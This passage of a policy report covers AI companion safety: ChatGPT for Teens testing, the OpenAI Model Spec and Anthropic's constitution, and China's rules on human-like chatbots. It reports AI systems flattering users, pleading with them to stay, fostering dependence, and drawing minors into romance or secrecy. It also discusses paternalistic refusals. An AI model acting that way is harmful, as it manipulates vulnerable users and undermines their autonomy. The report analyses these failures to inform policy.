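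Character.AI enforced the change by combining its own age assurance tools with those of other companies. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted questions about how the age checks would work. Little is known about how often the checks fail or what happened to the teenagers who lost their characters. The grief of Replika and Soulmate users suggests that some took the loss badly, though the shrinking time limit at least gave them four weeks to adjust. Some may instead have entered a false age or moved to another app.

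### What changes in ChatGPT

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and changed how it treats them. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and, on 18 August 2026, combined these and other protections in ChatGPT for Teens, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version applies to users who give an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system predicts to be under 18, and it reminds them to take breaks. Under OpenAI's written principles for minors, the chatbot should refuse romantic role-play, avoid romantic language and not imply that it has feelings. This resembles a style that is kind but plainly artificial, which seemed promising in the research on dependence, though no trial has tested it on teenagers.

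Other changes apply only if a parent has linked an account to the teenager's. The parent can set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off memory, voice or image generation. In the British trial of adults, memory made almost no difference to attachment, so turning it off may protect a teenager's privacy more than it prevents dependence. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI alerts them in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder. A teenager can unlink the account, but the parent is notified, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

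Parents may expect too much of these controls. Lueks and colleagues describe an internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, in which supervision tools had little measurable effect on compulsive use of social media. Stressful events in a teenager's life predicted overuse better than supervision did.

### What testers posing as teenagers found

The most detailed outside test of these protections is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. Testers from the institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before the August launch and some after.

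Age prediction failed in this test. Over a week, the testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts, with mentions of puberty, lockers and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version, even after they repeatedly said they were 13 and it replied with a remark about what people are like "at 13". OpenAI's model relies partly on how people use an account over time, so a real child's account might provide more evidence than a week of scripted prompts. But a plain statement of age seems like enough to trigger at least a check.

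Results were mixed on accounts registered to teenagers. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler reports that when clinicians thought a crisis resource was needed, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of replies after the launch, down from 33% before. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her she didn't have to stop.

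The testers received no parental alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts, even after discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The only four alerts they received came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says they also failed well after that. A system that alerts parents only after repeated sensitive conversations would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it could miss a teenager who mentions suicide only once.

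Other updates to ChatGPT during the summer could explain some of the differences between the results before and after the launch. The institute takes money from companies whose products it rates, though it says they have no influence on the results. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. The findings clearly show that parents shouldn't rely on the alerts, but the test didn't examine what teenagers would use instead of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that they would be safer without it.

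### Privacy and access to help

In the Australian research that Lueks and colleagues review, many teenagers found it invasive for a platform to monitor their activity to enforce age rules. ChatGPT's provider already holds their conversations, so predicting their age requires little new information. But using private conversations to classify people is a further intrusion, and it gives companies a reason to keep more data. A signal from the phone or a token would achieve much the same with less data.

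The more serious objection is that restrictions may cut teenagers off from help. RAND found that most of the young people who turned to a chatbot when upset had told nobody about it. Lueks and colleagues warn that parental controls can harm gay and transgender teenagers who want support without their parents knowing. A teenager who fears an alert can also claim to be an adult, and would then probably lose the other protections.

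Defenders of the restrictions can reply that teenagers don't need a romantic character to get help, and that ChatGPT still answers their questions about sexuality or depression without showing parents the conversation. This reply is persuasive as long as the teenage version still discusses painful subjects. The objection would be much stronger if the filters led to evasive answers, or if more providers shut minors out altogether.

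Providers could avoid part of the problem of identifying minors by giving everyone the same protections. Adults lose almost nothing when a chatbot doesn't plead with them to stay, or when it offers a working helpline in a crisis, and nobody has to prove their age to benefit. Age checks would then be needed mainly for things that adults may reasonably want but children should not have, such as sexual role-play.

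## What developers' own rules tell their models to do

Protections for users of all ages depend largely on how a developer wants its model to behave. A few developers publish this in a behavior specification. Two of the most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers the GPT models in ChatGPT and in other companies' apps, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both deal with flattery, reliance and crises, and both companies admit that their models don't always comply.

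### Who can change OpenAI's rules

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and the version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing it with the August 2026 version. OpenAI gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. Only OpenAI can change a system rule, for example to suit a user's age. A business customer that builds an app on the model can switch off a developer-level rule. Users can also switch off a user-level rule, but only explicitly, while a hint from the context is enough to override a guideline.

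The table shows the levels OpenAI (2025) gave some relevant rules in October 2025. Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the ranking system has hardly changed since. Individual rules can move between levels, though. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its rule on limiting the side effects of a model's actions from root to user level.

| Rule in October 2025 | Level | Who can switch it off |
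|---|---|---|
| Form no relationship that undermines the user's ties to other people | Root | Nobody |
| Don't pursue revenue for OpenAI | Root | Nobody |
| Give information, not definitive medical, legal or financial advice | Developer | Business customer |
| Show empathy and offer crisis resources when discussing mental health | User | Business customer or user |
| Don't lie to or mislead the user | User | Business customer or user |
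| Don't avoid a topic just because it is controversial | Guideline | Business customer or user, even by implication |

A companion app could therefore tell the model not to offer crisis resources, although the fixed rules against causing physical harm would still apply. OpenAI promises more in ChatGPT itself, where users should have easy access to safety-critical information and personalization should never override any rule above a guideline. OpenAI encourages business customers to do the same but doesn't require it, so a person in crisis may be better protected in ChatGPT than in a companion app that runs on the same model.

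OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that businesses that restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That may be true of excessive restrictions, but the market is a poor safeguard against flattery, because people in the experiments described earlier preferred flattering replies.

### What the Model Spec requires on flattery, crises and reliance

In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't say yes to everything. The model may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 2026 version keeps the ban on telling people what they want to hear.

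OpenAI illustrates many of its rules with sample replies. One example involves a user who believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The model should ask whether the newscasters have ever failed to match his thoughts, without confirming or mocking his belief. If he is also distressed, it should suggest talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, and mention emergency help in case he feels unsafe. The recommended reply to the calmer user begins by agreeing that he seems to have noticed a strong link, which is rather accommodating given that the rule is meant to stop models from encouraging delusions.

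OpenAI sides with those who want a chatbot to stay in the conversation when a user is in crisis. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings, offer resources suited to their location and never change the subject or quit. In one example that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model tells a suicidal user that it isn't a therapist and names a hotline, much like the brush-off that Mehrotra complained about.

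The rule on human relationships is stricter. The model may be warm to a lonely user, but it shouldn't say that it wishes it could hold her or that she makes it happy. It also must not start flirting or otherwise escalate emotional closeness unprompted. Because this is a root rule, a business customer apparently couldn't have the model play a devoted girlfriend who flirts first, even if adult subscribers wanted one.

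### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The other four are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

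The new version has more guidance on memory. The model should carry over preferences from earlier conversations, but distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. It shouldn't make unfounded claims about what it has stored or forgotten. The model should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and it shouldn't become a substitute for those people.

OpenAI removed most of its detailed instructions on style, including those to be warm and to love humanity, and left style largely to users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style and that OpenAI should have made it more prominent. The objection is reasonable, though it is hard to say how much the phrase affected a model's replies. Dropping the instruction to be warm may improve accuracy, since models trained for warmth made more mistakes with sad users. But it also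 gives companies that sell AI companions more control over how those companions treat users.

### The written principles for minors

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers without condescension but not as adults, and to be clear about what teenagers can expect. The model should take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous activities, drugs, eating disorders and requests to keep secrets about something unsafe. If danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

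The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they also have enough contact with other people, and that trusted adults should supervise their use.

In October 2026 OpenAI moved these principles into the part of the Model Spec on minimizing harm. All the rules in that part apply to minors, and the model should also involve a trusted adult when a minor's safety is at stake. Some of the principles are much easier to test than others. A tester can easily see whether a model agreed to romantic role-play, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it was condescending to a 16-year-old. The principles also have no effect when age prediction mistakes a child for an adult.

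### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to The Decoder, it relies much less on fixed rules and reserves them for what the company calls hard constraints. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. If the model follows this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person, it may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping.

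Under the constitution, Claude should consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request, without being paternalistic. Flattery, encouraging isolation and moralizing all count as failures of care. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to what the opening section called considered preference. Most people who ask for a computer script don't want to learn programming, so relying on Claude for it is fine. Claude should give emotional support to someone who turns to it for that, while showing that it cares whether they have support elsewhere.

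Businesses can give Claude a persona and restrict what it discusses, but they can't turn it against the people it talks to. Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business instructs. This rule is harder to switch off than OpenAI's 2025 default on crisis resources. Users can tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as they show no signs of being in danger.

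A test based on reflection is hard to apply when the chatbot influences what the person thinks. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that people who talk to AI for a long time can enter a loop where it keeps validating their views. After months of this, a user may sincerely endorse a reliance that would have alarmed them at the start. It might be fairer to ask what they would have said before the loop began, but a model often has no record of that.

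### Autonomy and paternalism

Both companies are trying to keep their models from overriding what adults ask for, which treats them like children, and from serving every request, which can help people harm themselves. In March 2026 OpenAI defended its chain of command, the rules for whose instructions prevail, on grounds of autonomy and intellectual freedom. It argued that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. This is a strong argument when hundreds of millions of people with different religions and politics use the same model.

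But OpenAI wants its models to do more than follow instructions literally. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 version of its rules, the company says a model should point out what the user may have overlooked, such as that they are likely to regret an angry email, and then let the user decide. It criticizes models that seek immediate approval and models that privately decide what somebody "really" wants. A model shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone would choose after reflection as a choice they have already made.

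日本時事新聞 gives the example of a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Ordering it without comment would ignore the earlier request, but refusing would take that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

Asking is clearly the best response here, but the example is easy because the question takes a few seconds and a cake does little harm. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Suppose a man has asked his chatbot to send him to bed at midnight. At one in the morning, after a quarrel with his brother, he wants to talk and says that tonight is an exception. He says the same on each of the next ten nights. By then, the model would learn little from asking again,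 and it has to choose between his original request and his wish to keep talking.

In one of OpenAI's earlier examples, the model doesn't defer to the user. Someone who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply lists no flights and encourages the person to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust. Few psychiatrists would object, but the model has to treat the user's wish as a symptom. A tired student excited about the Northern Lights could get the same reply and would be right to resent it.

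The case for deferring to an adult is strongest when a mistake would do little harm and could be undone, and when the person seems able to think clearly. Both companies' rules broadly follow this pattern, so they disagree less about paternalism than about how much to decide in advance. OpenAI's fixed levels make it easier for a user or a regulator to predict what the model will do and to show that it broke a rule. Anthropic's approach can suit unusual cases better, but outsiders will find it harder to tell a poor judgment from a defensible one.

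### An adult who asks never to hear about other people

A recently divorced man of 45 might tell his companion app never to mention other people again, because he is sick of being told to call his friends.

Under the 2025 Model Spec, a user's request that the model stop suggesting he call his friends has user-level authority, so the model should follow it unless it conflicts with a higher-level rule. The relevant root rule bars a relationship that undermines his capacity or desire for human contact, but it doesn't require the model to bring up his friends in every conversation. The model could therefore agree to his request and spend the evening discussing films with him.

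It couldn't promise never to mention anyone. If he later said he was cutting off all his friends because only the companion understood him, the root rule would override his instruction. In a similar example, OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge the user's frustration, warn that withdrawing from everyone may leave them lonelier, and suggest telling a friend how they feel. The app's owner couldn't change this by instructing the character to be jealous.

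If he became suicidal, his request would technically have enough authority to override the default of offering crisis resources. But OpenAI also tells the model to follow the intent behind an instruction. He made the request because he was tired of hearing about his friends and probably wasn't thinking of a crisis line, so the model should still offer one.

The October 2026 wording may give him a little more control, because the model should encourage human contact where this fits the user's goals, and he has said that it doesn't fit his. But the same version tells the model to avoid acting as a substitute for other people, which it would still be doing if it became his only company.

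Claude would instead start by considering whether he would endorse this arrangement on reflection. A sensible person might well want a few weeks without nagging after a divorce, so Claude could agree. As the weeks passed and he mentioned nobody else, Claude would have more reason to ask, once and gently, whether he still wanted this. If his life were in danger, Claude would give him emergency information regardless of his request or the app's instructions.

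The two models would probably behave alike on the first evening. They are more likely to differ months later, when the man has said nothing alarming but has gradually stopped seeing anyone. OpenAI's rule clearly covers a companion that encourages him to withdraw, but less clearly covers one that is only pleasant company. Anthropic's standard gives Claude a reason to raise his isolation even if Claude has done nothing to encourage it. Either model would need to remember enough of their earlier conversations to notice the change.

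### How rules become behavior, and who checks

A specification affects a model mainly through training, when the developer writes sample conversations that follow the rules and rewards replies that comply. Anthropic calls its constitution a crucial part of training and hopes that explaining the reasons behind it will help Claude apply it in new situations, but warns that Claude's replies may not always follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. In April 2025 it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite having a written rule against sycophancy.

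In early 2025, OpenAI began collecting difficult prompts to test whether its models follow each principle in the Model Spec. The prompts were written partly by models and reviewed by experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes later tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and reported that the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%.

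The share of replies that still fail depends on the starting rate, as with the gains OpenAI reported for long conversations. A 65% reduction would leave 7% of replies failing if 20% had failed before, but 0.7% if 2% had. OpenAI also wrote the standards, trained the model and graded the result.

Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders test products against them. In the assessment described earlier, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). A parent can compare such findings with the written principles for minors and see where the product falls short of what OpenAI intended. Without published rules, a company can more easily claim that its product behaved as intended.

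### What other developers publish

Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin. Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI don't appear to have published anything as detailed as the Model Spec or the constitution on how a model should treat a lonely or dependent user. Google has short guidelines for its Gemini app, mostly about content to avoid. xAI has posted some of the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, which show the chatbot's standing instructions but not what xAI rewards in training. Character.AI's public rules mainly cover what users may do with its characters.

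Unpublished rules can differ greatly from what the public would expect. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

ByteDance, MiniMax and DeepSeek don't appear to have published behavior specifications either. They may well have internal ones, since any developer that rates replies needs a standard to rate them by. But users of Doubao or Xingye can't check a reply against the company's stated intentions, the way users of ChatGPT and Claude can. The Chinese government has published the country's most detailed account of how a chatbot should treat users who are attached to it or in distress.

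## China's rules for human-like interactive services

The Interim Measures regulate chatbots with an approach that China first used on video games and phones. Since 2021, online games have been open to minors only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Mobile internet providers must also offer a minor mode that parents can turn on, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*. A 2023 regulation on generative AI vaguely called for action against addiction, but the authorities never followed up on it.

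Chinese policy experts then began to discuss the American lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. In September 2025, an influential Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI among the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Chinese media had also reported a case in China that June, in which a chat app drew a 10-year-old girl, who had told it her age, into sexual conversations and into cutting her wrist (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*).

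The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, as announced in 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The CAC and four other government departments issued the final text on 10 April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, translates all 32 articles into Japanese.

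### Which services the rules cover

Article 2 covers services that use AI to simulate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support, through text, images, audio or video. It exempts customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper that a pupil confides in every night could come under the rules.

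Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, considers "sustained" the decisive word, but it can be hard to apply. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks about the weather and what she can eat with diabetes, and thanks it for its answers. Each question is an ordinary request for information, but the daily conversations may also keep her company.

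The rules probably don't reach providers based abroad. Latham &amp; Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that they don't mention foreign providers, whereas the 2023 regulation expressly included them. The rules apply only to services for the public in China, so Chinese companies' products for foreign users also seem to fall outside them. MiniMax would then have to follow the rules in Xingye but not in Talkie.

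### What Article 8 forbids

Article 8 bars providers from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. It also bars them from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Providers may not, under the same article, cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependence or addiction, "damaging users' real interpersonal relationships", in Latham & Watkins' translation.

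It is unclear whether a provider breaks this last rule by flattering users without any visible effect on their relationships, because the Chinese wording quoted in 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, places the phrases side by side. If a regulator has to show damage to friendships or family ties, the ban will be hard to enforce, because even month-long trials have struggled to establish such damage. Article 10 may be easier to enforce. It forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction. An internal plan to increase users' attachment could be evidence of such a goal, even if nobody could identify a user who had been harmed.

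The same list begins with political bans. Providers may not generate content that incites subversion of the state, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own), violates core socialist values or conducts illegal religious activities. These limits also affect emotional support. If a woman wants to talk about her brother's arrest at an unregistered church, a cautious provider may have its companion change the subject. Providers also may not draw out users' private information, a ban that is hard to reconcile with a service people confide in.

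### Crises and emergency contacts

Article 12 requires providers to have users register and supply necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotions, the service must promptly generate calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

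The second level also applies when a user has suffered a major financial loss or is about to. If an elderly man tells his AI companion that he is transferring his savings to a stranger, the provider might call his daughter. General tests of crisis response rarely cover such cases, although lonely people may be easy targets for fraud.

The duty to contact someone applies to adults as well as children. Providers don't need the user's consent at the time, and the text makes no exception for a violent guardian or a controlling contact. It also doesn't require a human to review the case first. Providers must protect privacy while looking for risks, but the article doesn't specify how much they may tell the contact. Review by trained staff would reduce false alarms, but it could take time, and Article 13 requires providers to act promptly.

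### Children and older people

Article 14 bars providers from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and parents can't authorize an exception. Providers may still offer minors other human-like services, such as a virtual friend or a fictional hero, but need a guardian's consent for children under 14. A 15-year-old may therefore talk to a virtual classmate without a guardian's consent, provided the character doesn't take on the role of a partner or relative.

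Providers must build a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. Unlike the gaming rules, the text sets no maximum number of minutes. Providers must also take effective measures to identify minors, switch them to the minor mode or take other prescribed steps, and offer a way to appeal. The article doesn't prescribe a method for identifying minors or an acceptable error rate.

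The rules for older people are much looser. Article 15 requires companies to give guidance on healthy use, display prominent warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly, along with services for children and for groups with special needs. The government is trying to limit some emotional uses of AI while expanding others.

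### Reminders, exits and personal data

Article 18 requires providers to make clear to users that they are talking to AI, and to repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Providers must also remind every user of the time spent after each two hours of continuous use. None of the trials described earlier tested this measure.

Article 19 has better experimental support. Providers must offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword. They may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. This rule covers the messages De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using to hold on to users who say goodbye. Under Article 20, a provider that closes a service must tell users in advance if it can, but the article sets no minimum notice period.

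Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chat history. Providers need separate consent before they train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information. Chinese law counts medical information, religious beliefs and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. Providers should therefore need separate consent to train on a user's account of her depression, but probably not on her opinions about films.

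### Assessments, app stores and fines

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and submit a report to the provincial internet regulator when its service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Article 22 also requires an assessment, regardless of user numbers, when a provider launches a human-like service, adds such a feature or makes a major technical change. The report must cover crisis handling, training data, complaints, protections for minors and the elderly, and how long people use the service. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a company on site.

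App stores must check whether an app has completed its assessment and filings. If an app breaks the rules, they must refuse to list it, add a warning, suspend it or remove it. This gives regulators a quick way to act against a small developer.

Fines under the Interim Measures are low. If other laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. When a provider refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000). Other laws allow much larger fines, including up to 5% of annual turnover for serious violations of the personal information law. For a large company, removal from the app stores would probably matter more than a fine under the Interim Measures.

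### What changed between the draft and the final text

The final text is narrower than the draft in some respects and stricter in others. In the table, the draft's definition comes from the official draft, and its requirements come from Singer and Sheehan's description.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with people | Only sustained emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
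| User clearly raises suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and offers help |
| Emergency contacts | Required for minors and the elderly | Required for users in general |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's permission | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance, warnings and help |
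| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Easy exit | Required for emotional companionship services | Required for all services covered |

Singer and Sheehan anticipated two of these changes in February. They doubted that the CAC would impose such strict rules on nearly every chatbot, because it wanted Chinese AI to remain competitive. They also thought the training rule was especially likely to be softened, since almost all the companies use conversations to improve their models. Their reasoning fits the final text, but it isn't the regulator's explanation.

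The human takeover was difficult to organize, and the legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that it could make a crisis worse. Someone who thought a conversation was private might be alarmed when a stranger suddenly joined it. The final text removes that danger but creates another by requiring providers to contact someone the user knows in cases involving any adult.

The reason for dropping the ban on imitating an elderly person's relatives is less clear. An imitation of a dead husband might comfort a widow, and companies may want to sell such services to an aging population. But the imitation might also make her easier to deceive. The final text largely leaves providers and users to decide whether to offer or use such imitations.

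### How a standard could define "emotional interaction"

Chinese regulators often put general duties in a regulation and leave the details to technical standards. Several months after the 2023 regulation on generative AI, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a document explaining how to test training data and models' replies. The standard and the regulation on labeling AI-generated content took effect on the same day.

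By February 2026, TC260 had invited submissions for a standard to accompany the rules on human-like services. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and committee member, proposed counting a conversation as emotional interaction if it meets at least two of three conditions:

- The system has an active function for recognizing emotions.
- The results of that function affect its replies.
- The system uses a "structured empathetic style".

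A bank's chatbot that detects anger and responds with shorter answers would meet the first two conditions, even if its replies were cold. A companion that calls its user "darling" but has no separate emotion detector might meet only the third. The result depends on what counts as recognizing emotions. A language model can respond to sadness in a message without a separate detector, and if that is enough, almost every modern chatbot will qualify when a user is upset. The proposal also predates the final text, which added the word "sustained", and the three conditions don't measure how long an interaction lasts.

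SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, expected national standards to supply the missing thresholds, though the CAC had not confirmed this. The thresholds were still missing when the rules took effect. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told 郭 in July that drafting the supporting standards was one of the next steps. Until those standards appear, providers have to decide for themselves when a friendly assistant counts as a regulated companion.

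### Why the largest apps removed their characters

Some of the largest companies withdrew features rather than make that decision. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its custom characters, which Chinese apps call "agents", on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance announced that Doubao would do the same on 15 July, and Alibaba's Qwen set the same date. Doubao users had until 15 October to view their data. ByteDance's notice also directed them to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

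The Interim Measures don't ban virtual partners for adults, so the companies went further than the text required. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the main reasons were high compliance costs and uncertain risks. He also said that people understand "emotion" differently, so companies can't be sure where the limit is.

Zhang Linghan gives a more specific explanation in 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). Users had created so many characters that platforms could hardly check each one, and a character registered as a work tool might remember its user's feelings and gradually become a companion. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University explains in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the long-term memory and fixed personas that made these characters useful also made sustained emotional interaction more likely.

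The withdrawal reduces the companies' legal risk more clearly than it reduces users' dependence. Users can still talk to Doubao's ordinary assistant about a divorce, even every night. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, calls this kind of change "functional drift" and doubts that regulators can control the risk by sorting services into types. A Chinese survey like the British one described at the start would help show how much of the problem the rules miss.

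### How users reacted

In 中国新闻周刊's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), users describe what they lost. Cheng Lu had talked for about a year and a half to a character from a television drama, turning to it during a bad period when other people dismissed her troubles. She cried when the closure notice appeared. Yang Shuming's boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She cloned his voice for a chatbot and added their shared memories. The notice came four days after she finished, and she felt she had lost him a second time.

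Some changes came before the rules took effect. Wu Han, who had talked to a "gentle older sister" character since October 2024, noticed in April that it had become colder. When she asked for a hug, it replied that she was too young. She suspected that the platform had already begun to adjust its characters. The experiments on Replika found similar grief after a companion's personality changed. Article 20 requires notice when a service closes but not when a character changes.

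The CAC's stated reasons for the rules, as quoted in 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, include risks to minors, information security, life and health, and ethics. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that some users suspect the government of trying to raise the birth rate. The suspicion is understandable because the rules aim to protect real relationships, but they leave adult virtual partners legal and don't mention marriage or children.

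Users who had paid for their characters also complained. On one complaints website, 程 found 344 complaints about agents by 15 July. In one, a user who claimed to be a minor had bought virtual currency for a custom companion, which the app then restricted without warning. The user couldn't find customer service. The total includes ordinary disputes over subscriptions, so it doesn't measure how many people the new rules affected.

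### Enforcement since the spring

Local regulators acted before the rules took effect, often after a newspaper's reporting. In April and May, reporters for Southern Metropolis Daily found that users of several companion apps could skip the minor mode with one tap. On 28 May, officials in Hangzhou said they had ordered one of these apps, EchoMe, off the app stores for changes, and it hadn't returned by 21 July. Another, Zhumengdao, began requiring real-name checks from adults. A third companion app, MoMood, suspended its service in May, and by mid-July it offered users under 18 only English practice and educational help with their emotions.

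The Shanghai regulator removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules, according to the technology commentator Tian Feng. The removals show that regulators can act on a large scale, but the figure does not measure how many harmful agents remain or how quickly users replace the ones removed.

On 14 July, the day before the rules took effect, the same newspaper tested the minor modes of ten companion apps. 南都N视频's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) reports that all ten had such a mode, but only two checked users' identity, and none completely blocked intimate relationships. Zhumengdao asked for proof of age as soon as a reporter claimed to be a 12-year-old pupil. But in its minor mode, a character agreed to become the reporter's partner and asked for a promise not to love anyone else.

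Some apps refused a direct request for a boyfriend but allowed the romance when the reporter added a line of plot. The reporter wrote in brackets that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other, and the character then treated the romance as established. In the app Maoxiang, a character agreed to be the user's father and told the user to confide only in him from then on. These apps seem to have screened individual requests without tracking how a relationship developed. A later filter would have to check the whole conversation, including changes to the story.

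Those tests came a day too early to prove violations, but when reporters returned to the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji from 15 July, they found new identity checks but also sexualized characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July, the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online (彭, 2026, *AI伴侣乱象调查续*). The first phase targeted AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content, among other problems. The second included checks on how minors enter and leave the restricted modes.

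Children could still get around the rules a month after they took effect. 新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) describes Zhou Qi, who was in her last year of junior high school and had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She had three adult accounts and one for minors. The adult accounts mostly recommended romances and had no time limit, while the minors' account offered friendship. Her case doesn't show how common the problem is, but a few tests by reporters have revealed more about the apps' modes for minors than the providers have.

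### Criticism from Chinese scholars

Many Chinese experts support the rules. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told 科技日报 that the rules set limits without stopping the development of custom agents. He expects higher costs in the short term but fewer low-quality and sexually suggestive products. Other experts accept the aims but criticize the definitions and methods.

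Zhang Linghan argues that the hardest problem is deciding when a provider must intervene. There is no numerical test for "inducing addiction" or for when a user's emotional state requires human help, so providers have no official guide to weighing missed cases against false alarms. Numerical limits would make the duty more predictable, but could miss unusual cases. Testing several thresholds and publishing the results before choosing one would be sensible.

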